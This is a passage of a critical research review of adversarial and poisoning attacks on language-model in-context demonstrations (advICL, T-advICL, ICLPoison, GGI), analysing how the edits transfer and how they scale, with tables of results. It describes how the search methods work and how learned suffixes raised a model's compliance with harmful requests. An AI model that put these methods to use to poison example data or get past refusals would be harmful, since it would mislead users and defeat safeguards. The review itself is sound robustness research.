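The paper's pseudocode is more lenient than its prose, since it also keeps edits that leave the accuracy unchanged. It would have kept the second row's edits too. Such sideways steps can lead out of a dead end, but they also let edits pile up without any gain. (The pseudocode also ranks words by their effect on the test input, which this attacker isn't supposed to know. That looks like a line copied from advICL, because the prose applies the search to the k chosen inputs.)

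T-advICL requires each new version of a demonstration to stay similar to both the previous version and the clean original. advICL also limits similarity to the original. Without that limit, two successive changes in the same direction, each at a cosine similarity of 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), would leave the text about 74 degrees from the original, a similarity of only 0.28. With 15 inputs and three rounds, a text could drift over 45 searches. If an edit breaks either limit, T-advICL's pseudocode undoes it and moves on to the next word, whereas advICL's pseudocode stops.

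The 45 searches take roughly as many queries as attacking 45 known inputs. For eight DBpedia demonstrations, the earlier estimate of 310 to 1,500 queries per search gives a total of 14,000 to 68,000, plus 675 to measure accuracy in step 4. The attacker makes these queries only once and uses the same edits for every later input.

Wang and colleagues took the idea from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), who looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of small pixel changes that misleads an image classifier when added to almost any image. Both groups built up their changes by going through a set of examples one by one. An attacker using the image method still has to add the pattern to each new picture, which requires access to the input. Demonstrations already come before every input, so an attacker only has to alter them once. Unlike misspellings, however, pixel changes can be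 added together and scaled down to fit a limit.

### Results on inputs outside the set

Wang and colleagues tested T-advICL on LLaMA-7B only. The table gives accuracy in percent with eight demonstrations, and the transfer rate in brackets:

| Dataset | Labels | Clean | advICL's edits, reused | T-advICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 14 | 78.6 | 52.7 (33) | 21.7 (72) |
| TREC | 6 | 59.4 | 54.3 (9) | 29.7 (50) |
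| SST-2 | 2 | 93.7 | 71.4 (24) | 55.3 (41) |
| RTE | 2 | 63.9 | 65.3 (−2) | 57.7 (10) |

(The sentence that describes the improvement on DBpedia gives it backwards, as a rise "from 72.32% to 32.96%".)

T-advICL did better than simple reuse on every dataset, and its transfer rate rises with the number of labels. This is because one fixed set of edits can reduce the model to guessing but can hardly push its accuracy any lower, and guessing is right half the time with two labels but only 7% of the time with 14. An attack that only reduced the model to guessing would have a transfer rate of 91% on DBpedia, 72% on TREC, 47% on SST-2 and 22% on RTE.

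The results look more alike when measured against those levels. T-advICL removed 88% of LLaMA-7B's advantage over guessing on SST-2, 80% on DBpedia, 70% on TREC and 44% on RTE. The 10% understates the attack on RTE because the model had little advantage to lose there, but RTE is still the weakest of the four results by either measure. The paper doesn't report which wrong labels the model chose, so it's unclear whether the model was guessing or giving nearly every input the same label.

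More inputs in the set make the attack stronger. As k increased with R fixed at 3, the model's average accuracy under attack fell, and so did its variance. One likely reason is that accuracy is a coarse measure on a small set. With 15 inputs, it moves in steps of 6.7 points, so an edit that would lower accuracy by three points on the whole dataset will often look useless in step 4. A small set also makes it easier to find edits that work only on the inputs in it. Wang and colleagues don't report the final accuracy on the 15 inputs, so it is unclear how much of the effect is lost on new inputs.

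More rounds helped up to about the third, after which accuracy levelled off. The paper recommends R = 3 to balance strength against computation.

Some of T-advICL's advantage over advICL could come from altering the texts more heavily rather than from choosing better edits. advICL stops as soon as the model's answer to its single input changes, while T-advICL can keep adding edits through 45 searches. The paper doesn't report how many words each method changed in these experiments, and its figures for text quality cover only advICL's demonstrations. Letting advICL continue until it had made as many changes as T-advICL would show how much the extra edits matter.

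T-advICL also works best when the demonstrations stay together, because its edits are tuned to one set in one order. This suits a fixed prompt but not a retriever that picks new examples for each input. GGI has a similar set-up, although its goal of pushing every answer in the same direction is easier. ICLPoison is better suited to a retriever because it alters each stored text separately.

### A new attack on a new template, and old edits in a new template

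Two different experiments can support the claim that an attack works "across templates". In one, the attacker reruns the whole search on the new template, which shows that the method isn't tied to one layout. In the other, the attacker keeps the edits made for the old template and changes only the layout around them, which shows how well the attack works when the attacker has guessed the layout wrongly.

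Wang and colleagues reran advICL from scratch on the bare SST-2 template, and it succeeded more often than on the original one. This is partly because the template itself is weak. GPT2-XL's clean accuracy with it was 49.8%, no better than guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether misspellings found with one template, such as "awufl" and "fnuny", would still flip the answer in the other.

He and colleagues did the second. They made ICLPoison's edits with an arrow between each text and its label, then put the same edited texts into a template with a hyphen instead and into one with "Q:" before the text and "A:" before the label. This is Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2, in percent:

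| Demonstrations | Arrow | Hyphen | Q and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6 | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| Random labels | 82.1 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Synonyms | 18.5 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Characters | 26.8 | 30.6 | 28.5 |
| Suffix | 20.4 | 21.7 | 19.3 |

The synonym edits lowered accuracy by the same amount under all three templates, and the effect of the other two kinds changed by less than four points. The edits mostly became more effective in the two new templates, although edits usually become less effective outside the setting they were made for. In 24 of the 30 results from the new templates, covering five datasets and three kinds of edit, accuracy was lower than in the template used to make the edits. Clean accuracy was often lower in the new templates as well, which explains part of the difference.

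ICLPoison may disturb something that doesn't depend on the layout, as its design intends, but the template experiment didn't include random edits for comparison, so it can't show that the search is responsible. The puzzling scores far below chance also appear with the hyphen and with "Q:" and "A:", so they aren't specific to the arrow.

The three templates are also very similar. They differ in a few characters, and He and colleagues describe none of them as having an instruction line. LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy fell by 17 points when Wang and colleagues removed the instruction line and other parts of their prompt.

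### Other demonstrations in the same prompt

ICLPoison passes a harder test, because its altered demonstrations also work in prompts unlike those used to create them. The attacker edits each demonstration in a prompt that contains only that demonstration and a dummy query, but the experiments use five demonstrations drawn at random. Each altered demonstration therefore appears in a position and alongside demonstrations that the attacker did not use when editing it. All of ICLPoison's main results include this kind of transfer.

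An altered demonstration can lower accuracy even when the other demonstrations in the prompt are clean. When He and colleagues altered 10% of the stored SST-2 examples, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by more than 7%, and when they altered 20%, it fell by 15%. At the 10% rate, a random 5-shot prompt has a 41% chance of containing at least one altered example, and about 80% of those prompts contain exactly one. If the 7% means percentage points, prompts with at least one altered example lost about 17 points on average, which is a large drop given that most had four clean examples.

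GGI's suffixes are less robust when clean demonstrations are added to the prompt. The defence test described earlier showed this for older models, and Zhou and colleagues found the same with LLaMA-3.1-8B. Four altered SST-2 demonstrations cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 91.6% to 8.2%. Adding clean demonstrations raised it to 41.8% when they came before the altered ones and 43.8% when they came after. A developer who adds a few clean examples to the prompt could weaken the attack without knowing about it.

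Zhou and colleagues also attached the same learned suffixes to three different demonstration sets from SST-2 and three from Rotten Tomatoes, and tested each set on reviews from both datasets. They report high success rates throughout, but only in a bar chart, and the paper defines a success rate only for harmful requests. If the rate here is the share of reviews labelled "positive", a model that labelled every review correctly would score 50% on a balanced set, so only a rate well above that would be good evidence that the attack works. They conclude that the suffixes work whichever demonstrations the publisher chooses, but that is a strong claim to base on three sets per dataset.

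The suffixes "NULL" and "Remove" came from Rotten Tomatoes and also worked on SST-2, but the two datasets are closely related. Both consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the experiments used the same instruction and template for both. In 2013, Socher and colleagues built the collection behind SST-2 from the Rotten Tomatoes review sentences, which Pang and Lee had released in 2005. The test shows that the suffixes don't depend on particular reviews, but not whether they would work on product reviews or tweets, let alone on a task with other labels.

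### Changes of prompt that these papers did not test

None of the three papers takes a finished set of altered demonstrations and changes only their order. The random draws in ICLPoison's experiments vary both the selection and the order, so the effect of order alone is unknown. It could be large, since Lu and colleagues showed in 2021 that rearranging the same clean examples can greatly change a model's accuracy, and both T-advICL and GGI tune their edits with the order fixed. Shuffling the demonstrations might undo some attacks or strengthen others.

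The edited demonstrations are also untested with a new instruction or with new label words, such as "good" and "bad" in place of "Positive" and "Negative". Changing the label words might affect GGI most, because its search raises the probability of one specific label word. Zhou and colleagues also note that they added the extra tokens only at the end of a demonstration's text and haven't tried the beginning or the middle.

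Later work may have run some of these tests, but the closest study from 2026, by Qiu and colleagues, doesn't. It keeps the instruction, the label names and the order of the demonstrations fixed. It does analyse how the position of the altered examples affects the result, but its SST-2 examples are human-written edits, not examples found by a search.

Their definition of a useful demonstration helps interpret the transfer results. They measure a demonstration's utility as the model's error without it minus its error with it, averaged over a particular distribution of inputs, so the same example can help on one kind of input and hurt on another. They also test the model with no demonstrations, and on SST-2 it sometimes did better that way than with altered ones. Wang and colleagues don't report this no-demonstration baseline for T-advICL. It would show a developer who suspects tampering whether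 deleting the demonstrations is better than leaving them in.

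## Do altered demonstrations work on other models?

An attacker who alters a public collection of examples usually can't know which language model will be given them, so the edits have to work on a model that wasn't used to find them. Running an attack separately on several models, as Wang and colleagues did with advICL on three, doesn't test this, because each model gets edits made for it. Zhou and colleagues call GGI's success on LLaMA-3.1-8B a sign of "superior transferability", but they learned new suffixes on that model with its own gradients. Their transfer tests change the demonstrations and the dataset but keep the model the same.

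Two of the studies did move finished edits from one model to another. Both started from LLaMA-2-7B, and they reached opposite results.

### advICL's edits failed on a second model

Yu and colleagues used RTE with eight demonstrations per prompt. They crafted attacks on a small model, then tested the same attacks on larger models of the same family and on models from other families (Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B). Most of their seven attacks kept an attack success rate of 15% to 40% on models of similar size. They report that the exception, advICL, "cannot transfer between models".

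The particular edits did not carry over to the target models, but those models were still vulnerable to misspelled demonstrations. Yu and colleagues ran most of the attacks directly on LLaMA-2-13B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and the attacks worked. Vicuna-7B was especially sensitive to advICL.

Three of the attacks that carried over to other models edit the test input, and two put wrong labels on the demonstrations. None alters the wording of correctly labelled demonstrations. Edits to the test input can change its meaning. In one published example, the attack turned "heap leaching", a mining method, into "heap leachmanufacturing", and the model's answer about a statement on the method changed from true to false. A careful reader might also hesitate over that statement. Wrong labels could mislead any model that learns from labels. A misspelled word in a correctly labelled demonstration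 gives different models no such shared reason to err.

advICL also had less success to lose. On LLaMA-2-7B, with retrieved demonstrations, its ASR on RTE averaged only 25%, while the attacks on test inputs and labels averaged between 64% and 95%. If those attacks fell to between 15% and 40%, they kept somewhere between a sixth and two-thirds of their strength. The same shares would leave advICL with an ASR of 4% to 16%. The RTE test set has 277 items, of which the model labelled about 200 correctly, so 4% is eight answers, few enough for chance to hide. The true result may be a weak transfer and not a complete absence of one.

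### ICLPoison's edits kept most of their effect on open models

He and colleagues used Llama2-7B to make ICLPoison's edits, then tested the altered demonstrations on five other open models: Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J-6B, Falcon-7B and MPT-7B. On SST-2, MPT-7B's accuracy fell from 89.0% to about 29% with each kind of edit, and Pythia-2.8B's fell from 76.5% to between 34% and 39%.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy on open models as more than 30%. All 75 falls across the five datasets exceed 30% when measured as a share of clean accuracy. In percentage points, 57 exceed 30 and the other 18 lie between 20 and 30. The 30% figure understates the falls on SST-2, where the smallest was 38 points.

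He and colleagues also attacked each of these models with edits made on the model itself, so comparing the two sets of results shows how much less effective the attack is when it uses a surrogate. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models and five datasets. Clean accuracy is 66.4%.

| Edit | Made on the model itself | Made on Llama2-7B | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
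| Synonyms | 13.6 | 28.7 | 71% |
| Characters | 17.7 | 29.8 | 75% |
| Suffix | 13.6 | 28.2 | 72% |

The altered demonstrations did nearly three-quarters as much damage on other models as on the original one. The paper finds that synonym substitutions and added suffixes are stronger than character edits after transfer, but the three averages differ by less than two points. Character edits are weaker on the original model but lose slightly less of their effect in transfer, which closes most of the gap.

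Without a test of random edits, it is unclear how much of this transfer depends on the search. With the transferred edits, all five models still scored below guessing on SST-2, at under 42%.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost much less

He and colleagues put the same Llama2-7B edits into prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023. Accuracy is in percent, with five demonstrations:

| Model and dataset | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
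|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, SST-2 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Cola | 75.6 | 76.3 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Emo | 73.8 | 72.4 | 65.4 | 63.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Poem | 51.4 | 53.3 | 39.7 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AG's News | 85.6 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, SST-2 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4, Cola | 85.8 | 82.1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
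| GPT-4, Emo | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4, Poem | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4, AG's News | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 13 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10 for GPT-4, compared with 38 for the five open models. Some of GPT-4's losses were small, such as 4 points on Emo with synonyms, but others were substantial, such as on SST-2, where synonyms raised its error rate from 4.9% to 18.5%. Every kind of edit also lowered accuracy more than random labels did in all ten rows.

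The altered demonstrations hurt GPT-4 most on Cola and Poem. Cola is a poor test of transfer because the edits can make its labels false. A strong model that detected the false labels might answer wrongly because it had learned from them.

The paper's figures don't support its claim that GPT-4 is particularly susceptible to character replacement. Character edits lowered GPT-4's score by 9 points on average, less than synonyms (11) or suffixes (11). They were the most harmful kind only on Emo and AG's News, by margins of 0.2 and 0.1 points.

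He and colleagues suggest that the losses were smaller because these models are larger and because the edits were made on a surrogate. Nobody in these studies searched for edits on GPT-4 itself, so the two effects can't be separated directly, but the open models allow a rough comparison. They lost only 12 to 15 fewer points when the edits were made on Llama2-7B instead of on the model itself, whereas GPT-4's loss was 28 points smaller than their average. Either Llama2-7B is a far worse surrogate for GPT-4 than for Falcon-7B, or GPT-4 is harder to mislead in this way.

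### Does size protect a model?

The paper's other claim about size is that models smaller than the surrogate, such as Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B, are more vulnerable to its edits. The averages over all five datasets and three kinds of edit point the other way:

| Model | Clean | With Llama2-7B's edits | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 64.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 64.5 | 27.6 | 36.9 |
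| Pythia-6.9B | 66.2 | 30.5 | 35.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 68.1 | 28.0 | 40.1 |
| MPT-7B | 68.3 | 26.1 | 42.2 |

The smallest model lost the fewest points. The fairest comparison is between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, which belong to the same family, and Pythia-6.9B lost three points more. These sizes are too close together to show much, so the paper's evidence for an effect of size depends on the two OpenAI models. Those models differ from the open ones in many ways besides size, including their training to follow instructions.

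Yu and colleagues found that the average attack success rate of transferred attacks was about 6 points lower on LLaMA-2-70B than on LLaMA-2-13B, and they conclude that larger models tend to be more robust. That average covers attacks on test inputs and labels, and because advICL didn't transfer, it is almost no evidence about reworded demonstrations. If the attacker made the edits on the 7B model, the drop may instead be because the 70B model resembles it less than the 13B model does. Attacking each size directly would show whether the larger model is more robust or just less similar, but Yu and colleagues judged direct attacks on the 70B model too slow and expensive.

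The pattern did not hold for Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of several specialised sub-networks, called experts. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer. Attacks transferred to it at least as well as to the ordinary Mistral-7B-Instruct, whereas Yu and colleagues note that an earlier study of image models found the opposite. They suggest that altered words may change the router's choices and send tokens to less suitable experts. This is a guess, because they didn't record those choices, but comparing them on clean and altered prompts could check it.

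Instruction training may matter as much as size. Attacks that swap labels transferred less well to Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both trained to follow instructions, perhaps because such models rely less on their demonstrations. But Vicuna-7B was sensitive to a direct advICL attack, which doesn't fit that explanation.

### One search stops early and the other uses its whole budget

advICL stops as soon as one model changes one answer, so its edits push that answer just past the tipping point. The invented example below shows why this could prevent transfer. The edits lower the first model's probability for the correct answer, "Negative", from 0.62 to 0.47. On the log-odds scale, where the value is ln(P(Negative) / P(Positive)), that is a shift of 0.61. The other columns apply the whole shift, or half of it, to two other models.

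| Model | Clean P(Negative) | Whole shift | Half the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one attacked | 0.62 | **0.47** | not applicable |
| A more confident model | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| A less confident model | 0.60 | **0.45** | 0.53 |

The more confident model still answers correctly even if the edits affect it as much as the model they were made for. If the edits have half that effect, both models answer correctly. An attacker who kept editing after the original model's answer first became wrong would have some margin for a weaker effect on other models.

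ICLPoison makes up to five edits in every demonstration, even if fewer would change the model's answer, so a prompt with five altered demonstrations can contain 25 edits. advICL can change the answer by altering a single word. ICLPoison's objective also isn't tied to one label's score on one input, so its edits may be less specific to a single decision.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies differ in other ways. He and colleagues didn't use RTE, where advICL's edits also failed to carry over to other inputs on the same model. Their open target models include GPT-J-6B, from 2021, while Yu and colleagues' targets include the stronger Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The two groups probably also scored answers differently.

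A direct test would run both searches on the same dataset and target models, with a forced choice between labels. advICL would keep editing after the answer first flips, with the second model's accuracy measured after each further edit. ICLPoison would run separately with one, two, three, four and five edits per demonstration. If the stopping rule explains the difference in transfer, advICL's attacks should transfer better with more edits, and ICLPoison's should transfer worse with fewer. If transfer still differs at equal numbers of edits, the objective is the more likely cause. Applying the same numbers of random edits would show how much of the transfer depends on the search.

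T-advICL is weak evidence that the stopping rule matters, since it keeps editing after the answer first changes and its demonstrations transfer better to new inputs. But it also selects edits for their effect on many inputs, which could explain the better transfer. Wang and colleagues didn't test the demonstrations on another model.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

A limited search of preprints found no test, on a model released in 2025 or 2026, of attacks that search for effective edits to correctly labelled demonstrations. The closest experiment is still the one Qiu and colleagues ran on Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5, but they did not search for either model's weak points.

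The newest model attacked in these four studies is LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 2024. Zhou and colleagues attacked it on film reviews and also tested its instruction-trained version on harmful requests, using demonstrations that answer such requests. With no demonstrations, the model did not refuse 2.2% of the requests. With four demonstrations and GGI's suffixes, that rose to 62.0%, while the competing attacks never exceeded 1.5%. This result applies to an attacker who has the model's weights. The newest model tested with edits carried over from another model is Gemma-7B, also from 2024.

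The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 don't give an estimate for current systems. Newer models may be harder to mislead with altered examples. But attackers can also use newer open models as surrogates, and a surrogate more similar to its target might produce edits that transfer better than Llama2-7B's did.

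## Does the attack get stronger as demonstrations are added?

Adding demonstrations usually makes a model more accurate, but it also gives an attacker more text to change. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes less robust as the number of demonstrations grows. In their experiments, advICL's attack success rate rose from one shot to four and from four to eight in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. Most of those rises reflect a stronger attack, but on one dataset the rise comes entirely from higher clean accuracy. Other attacks gained less or nothing from extra demonstrations.

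### advICL with one, four and eight demonstrations

The table shows LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy, then its attack accuracy, then the ASR in brackets, all in percent:

| Dataset | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 71.0 → 28.8 (59) | 78.4 → 6.8 (91) | 77.8 → 1.8 (98) |
| TREC | 53.4 → 31.0 (42) | 51.0 → 11.0 (78) | 58.4 → 5.4 (91) |
| RTE | 73.4 → 16.4 (78) | 59.0 → 0.2 (100) | 61.8 → 0.0 (100) |
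| SST-2 | 69.0 → 40.0 (42) | 81.8 → 45.8 (44) | 92.2 → 40.2 (56) |

On DBpedia, the attack got stronger as demonstrations were added. Between one shot and eight, accuracy under attack fell by 27 points, although clean accuracy rose by seven.

On SST-2, attack accuracy is about 40% with either one or eight demonstrations, so the ASR rose only because clean accuracy did. If clean accuracy had stayed at 69.0%, the ASR at eight shots would have been 41.7%, the same as at one shot. The result was similar with the bare SST-2 template, which has no instruction line. Between one shot and eight, LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy rose from 60.0% to 75.6%, its attack accuracy fell from 11.4% to 9.8%, and the ASR rose from 81% to 87%.

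Lengthening the SST-2 prompt from one demonstration to eight raises accuracy by 23 points without an attack but leaves accuracy under attack unchanged.

When the number of demonstrations increased from one to eight, accuracy under attack fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was SST-2 on LLaMA-7B. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 11.2% for GPT2-XL and from 57.4% to 27.4% for Vicuna-7B.

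Adding demonstrations sometimes lowers accuracy even without an attack. Vicuna-7B's clean accuracy on DBpedia dropped from 77.2% with one demonstration to 41.4% with eight, and clean accuracy also fell in three other combinations of model and dataset. In those cases, part of the rise in attack success rate may be because the model was already less accurate and therefore easier to mislead.

A single demonstration is also an odd starting point because it can show only one label. A model that has seen only one review, marked "Negative", may lean towards repeating that word. Going from one demonstration to four changes how clearly the prompt defines the task as well as how much text the attacker can edit.

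### From two demonstrations to sixteen

*Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* has the longest prompts of the four main studies. Yu et al. attacked LLaMA-2-7B with 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations in the prompt. The averages below come from the accuracies they report for each dataset. The first three rows are for randomly drawn demonstrations, and the last is for demonstrations chosen by the SBERT retriever.

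| Average over six datasets (%) | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Accuracy under advICL | 63.9 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 59.0 |
| ASR, random demonstrations | 17.7 | 21.6 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| ASR, SBERT demonstrations | 25.3 | 27.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain much of the rise. But using eight times as many demonstrations lowered accuracy under attack by only five points. With random demonstrations, accuracy under attack was lower at 16 shots than at two on all six datasets, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, even though individual results vary by several points between random draws.

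The trend at the highest shot counts is less certain. RTE and TREC have identical average attack accuracy at 16 shots, and also at two shots, where both are 60.73%, so at least one dataset's figures are probably wrong. Without those two datasets, the average ASR for random demonstrations is 20%, 25%, 28% and 27%, and the rise stops at eight shots.

In some settings, the attack weakened as demonstrations were added. On MNLI with SBERT, the attack success rate fell from 45% at two shots to 36% at 16. On the product reviews in CR, with random demonstrations, it peaked at four shots.

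### GGI needs several places to put its suffixes

GGI, the white-box attack that learns suffixes, depends more sharply on the number of demonstrations than advICL does. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B on negative SST-2 reviews, which GGI tries to make the model label "positive". Zhou and colleagues ran the other three searches for comparison.

| Accuracy on negative reviews (%) | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
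|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.0 | 91.6 | 81.0 |
| GGI | 73.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Greedy | 53.0 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| Square | 87.6 | 86.8 | 68.4 |
| TextAttack misspellings | 84.6 | 87.6 | 85.8 |

With two demonstrations, GGI changed few answers. With four it changed nearly all of them, and with eight it changed every one. Clean accuracy doesn't explain this, since it was lower with eight demonstrations than with two. Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-13B also became easier to attack. With two, four and eight demonstrations, accuracy on negative reviews under GGI was 42.2%, 19.0% and 0.8% for Vicuna-7B, and 37.8%, 13.4% and 0.0% for LLaMA-13B. OPT-6.7B was already at 0.0% with two demonstrations, so its accuracy could not fall further.

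Each demonstration carries its own suffix, so adding demonstrations gives GGI more tokens to choose. With LLaMA-7B's vocabulary, there are about a billion possible sets of suffixes for two demonstrations and about 10³⁶ for eight. Some of the sets for eight are likely to do much more damage than the best set for two, but the attacker has to find them.

Greedy, which uses no gradients, beat GGI at two shots but had almost no effect at four or eight. The same happened on Rotten Tomatoes, the other set of film reviews, where accuracy on negative reviews under Greedy was 78.8% at two shots and over 91% at four and eight. On this model, Greedy was more effective with fewer demonstrations, whereas Zhou and colleagues write that the baseline attacks become less effective. One possible reason is that extra demonstrations give the model more evidence of what the task is, so a weak search can no longer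 change its answer, while a strong search can still use the extra positions.

The effect of the misspellings did not consistently grow or shrink as demonstrations were added. Averaged over positive and negative reviews, the misspellings reduced the model's accuracy by 7%, 10% and 5% with two, four and eight demonstrations.

### T-advICL and ICLPoison show little gain

T-advICL looks for one set of edits that misleads the model on many unseen inputs. Its results on LLaMA-7B, with the transfer rate in brackets, follow no single pattern:

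| Dataset | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 63.2 → 17.1 (73) | 75.8 → 16.9 (77) | 78.6 → 21.7 (72) |
| TREC | 55.4 → 43.4 (22) | 52.3 → 31.0 (41) | 59.4 → 29.7 (50) |
| SST-2 | 66.6 → 56.3 (15) | 82.6 → 55.5 (33) | 93.7 → 55.3 (41) |
| RTE | 66.7 → 53.3 (20) | 65.3 → 56.3 (14) | 63.9 → 57.7 (10) |

Only TREC shows a clear fall in attack accuracy. On SST-2 the transfer rate nearly triples, but attack accuracy stays between 55% and 57%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the attack had little room to lower it further. As with advICL, the higher transfer rate reflects higher clean accuracy.

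On RTE the attack became weaker by both measures. Between one shot and eight, clean accuracy fell by about three points while accuracy under attack rose by more than four. The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many inputs they tested, so chance could account for some of them. The search settings may also matter. T-advICL tuned its edits on the same 15 inputs for the same three rounds regardless of prompt length, and a longer prompt may need a longer search to find edits that work on several inputs at once.

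ICLPoison, which edits each demonstration separately to distort the model's hidden states, is the clearest exception. He and colleagues tested it on Llama2-7B with three, five and seven demonstrations. The figures below average five datasets and the three kinds of edit:

| Average (%) | 3 shots | 5 shots | 7 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7 | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| Attack accuracy | 16.1 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
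| Points lost | 50.6 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Share of correct answers lost | 75.9 | 75.5 | 76.6 |

In He et al.'s experiments, the attack removed more points of accuracy as demonstrations were added, but only because clean accuracy rose. The share of correct answers lost stayed at about 76%. In 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and edit, the attacked model was more accurate with seven demonstrations than with three. He et al. write that more examples lead to a stronger poisoning effect, which is true only of the number of points lost.

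One possible reason for ICLPoison's flat result is that it edits each text separately, so a longer prompt gives the search no new combinations to try. advICL and GGI instead choose edits for all the demonstrations together. Accuracy under attack is also so low at three shots that it may have had little room to fall further.

### More edits and more tries

Besides affecting clean accuracy, a longer prompt lets the attacker make more edits. The similarity limit in advICL applies to each demonstration, so eight demonstrations allow roughly eight times as many edits as one. Yu and colleagues capped the edits at 15% of the text, which also allows more of them as the prompt grows.

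Attackers seem to have used this allowance. By the approximation given earlier, the BLEU scores that Wang and colleagues report for successful attacks on LLaMA-7B imply that about 3% of the words changed on SST-2 at one, four and eight shots. The text was several times longer at eight shots than at one, so the attacks changed several times as many words. On RTE, the share fell from about 5% at one shot to 1.7% at eight, but the text was eight times as long, so the attacks still changed nearly three times as many words.

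The second change is that the search has more words to try. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each demonstration has 20 words, that the attacker can try four edits on each, and that every try has an independent 0.5% chance of flipping the answer. One demonstration gives 80 tries and eight give 640:

```
1 − 0.995⁸⁰  = 33%
1 − 0.995⁶⁴⁰ = 96%
```

The attack success rate nearly triples even though no single edit has become more likely to change the model's answer. The true numbers would differ because real edits aren't independent and advICL keeps its earlier edits as it makes new ones.

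The same reasoning gives a rough test of the published curves. If the attack fails on one demonstration with probability q, and each further demonstration gave the attacker a fresh and equally good chance, it would fail on N demonstrations with probability q^N. The table compares that prediction with the ASRs observed on LLaMA-7B:

| Dataset | 1 shot, observed | 4 shots, predicted | 4 shots, observed | 8 shots, predicted | 8 shots, observed |
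|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 77.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| DBpedia | 59.4 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 99.9 | 97.7 |
| TREC | 42.0 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 98.7 | 90.8 |
| SST-2 | 41.9 | 88.6 | 44.0 | 98.7 | 56.4 |

None of the four curves rises faster than the prediction. The attacker's extra chances would therefore be enough to explain the increase, without assuming that a longer prompt makes the model more fragile. On SST-2 the observed rates are far below the prediction, so extra demonstrations must have made each chance less likely to succeed. That would make sense if eight correct examples make the model more confident about the review it is classifying.

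The prediction is probably too high in general, because test inputs differ in how easily their answers change. Almost any edit would flip the answer on some inputs and none would on others, so a second attempt on an input that survived the first is less likely to succeed than an average attempt.

### How many demonstrations must the attacker alter?

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker edited every demonstration or was able to. But someone who tampers with a public dataset may control only a few of the stored examples. In the test described earlier, He and colleagues found that altering 10% of the stored SST-2 examples lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by more than 7%, and altering 20% lowered it by 15%.

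Doubling the altered share raises the chance that a 5-shot prompt contains at least one altered example from 41% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and the average number of altered demonstrations per prompt from 0.5 to 1. If the reported losses are percentage points, each altered demonstration cost about 14 or 15 points. When He and colleagues altered all five, accuracy fell by between 62 and 70 points depending on the kind of edit, or 12 to 14 points per demonstration. The damage therefore grew almost in proportion to the number of altered demonstrations, with no threshold below which a few were harmless. (They also tested 50%, but give that result only in a chart.)

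Every prompt had five demonstrations, so these figures don't show whether the attack depends on the number of altered demonstrations or on their share. The difference matters for long prompts. If 10% of a dataset is altered, a 50-shot prompt almost certainly contains an altered example (99.5%), but the altered share is still about 10%. If one altered example were enough to change the answer, a system would become much more vulnerable as its prompts grew, but if the effect depended on the share, its vulnerability would hardly change.

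The 3-shot results suggest that the attack's strength depends on the share of demonstrations altered rather than the number. Altering all three demonstrations lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 55 to 70 points. If each altered demonstration lowered accuracy by 14 points, altering three of five would lower it by about 42. GGI also weakens when clean demonstrations are added to the altered ones, which fits this reading, although its suffixes had not been tuned with the clean ones present.

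ICLPoison did not get stronger when the prompt grew from three demonstrations to seven. It allows five edits in each demonstration, so its total budget rose from 15 edits to 35, while the share of demonstrations altered stayed at 100%. The model lost about the same share of its correct answers at each length.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the four studies varies the number of demonstrations while holding the attacker's resources constant. An experiment that did so could use prompts of N demonstrations, with N running from 2 to 64, in which the attacker may alter only m. It would need the following controls:

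- **A fixed total number of edits.** With eight edits, for example, the attacker could put all eight in one demonstration or one in each of eight.
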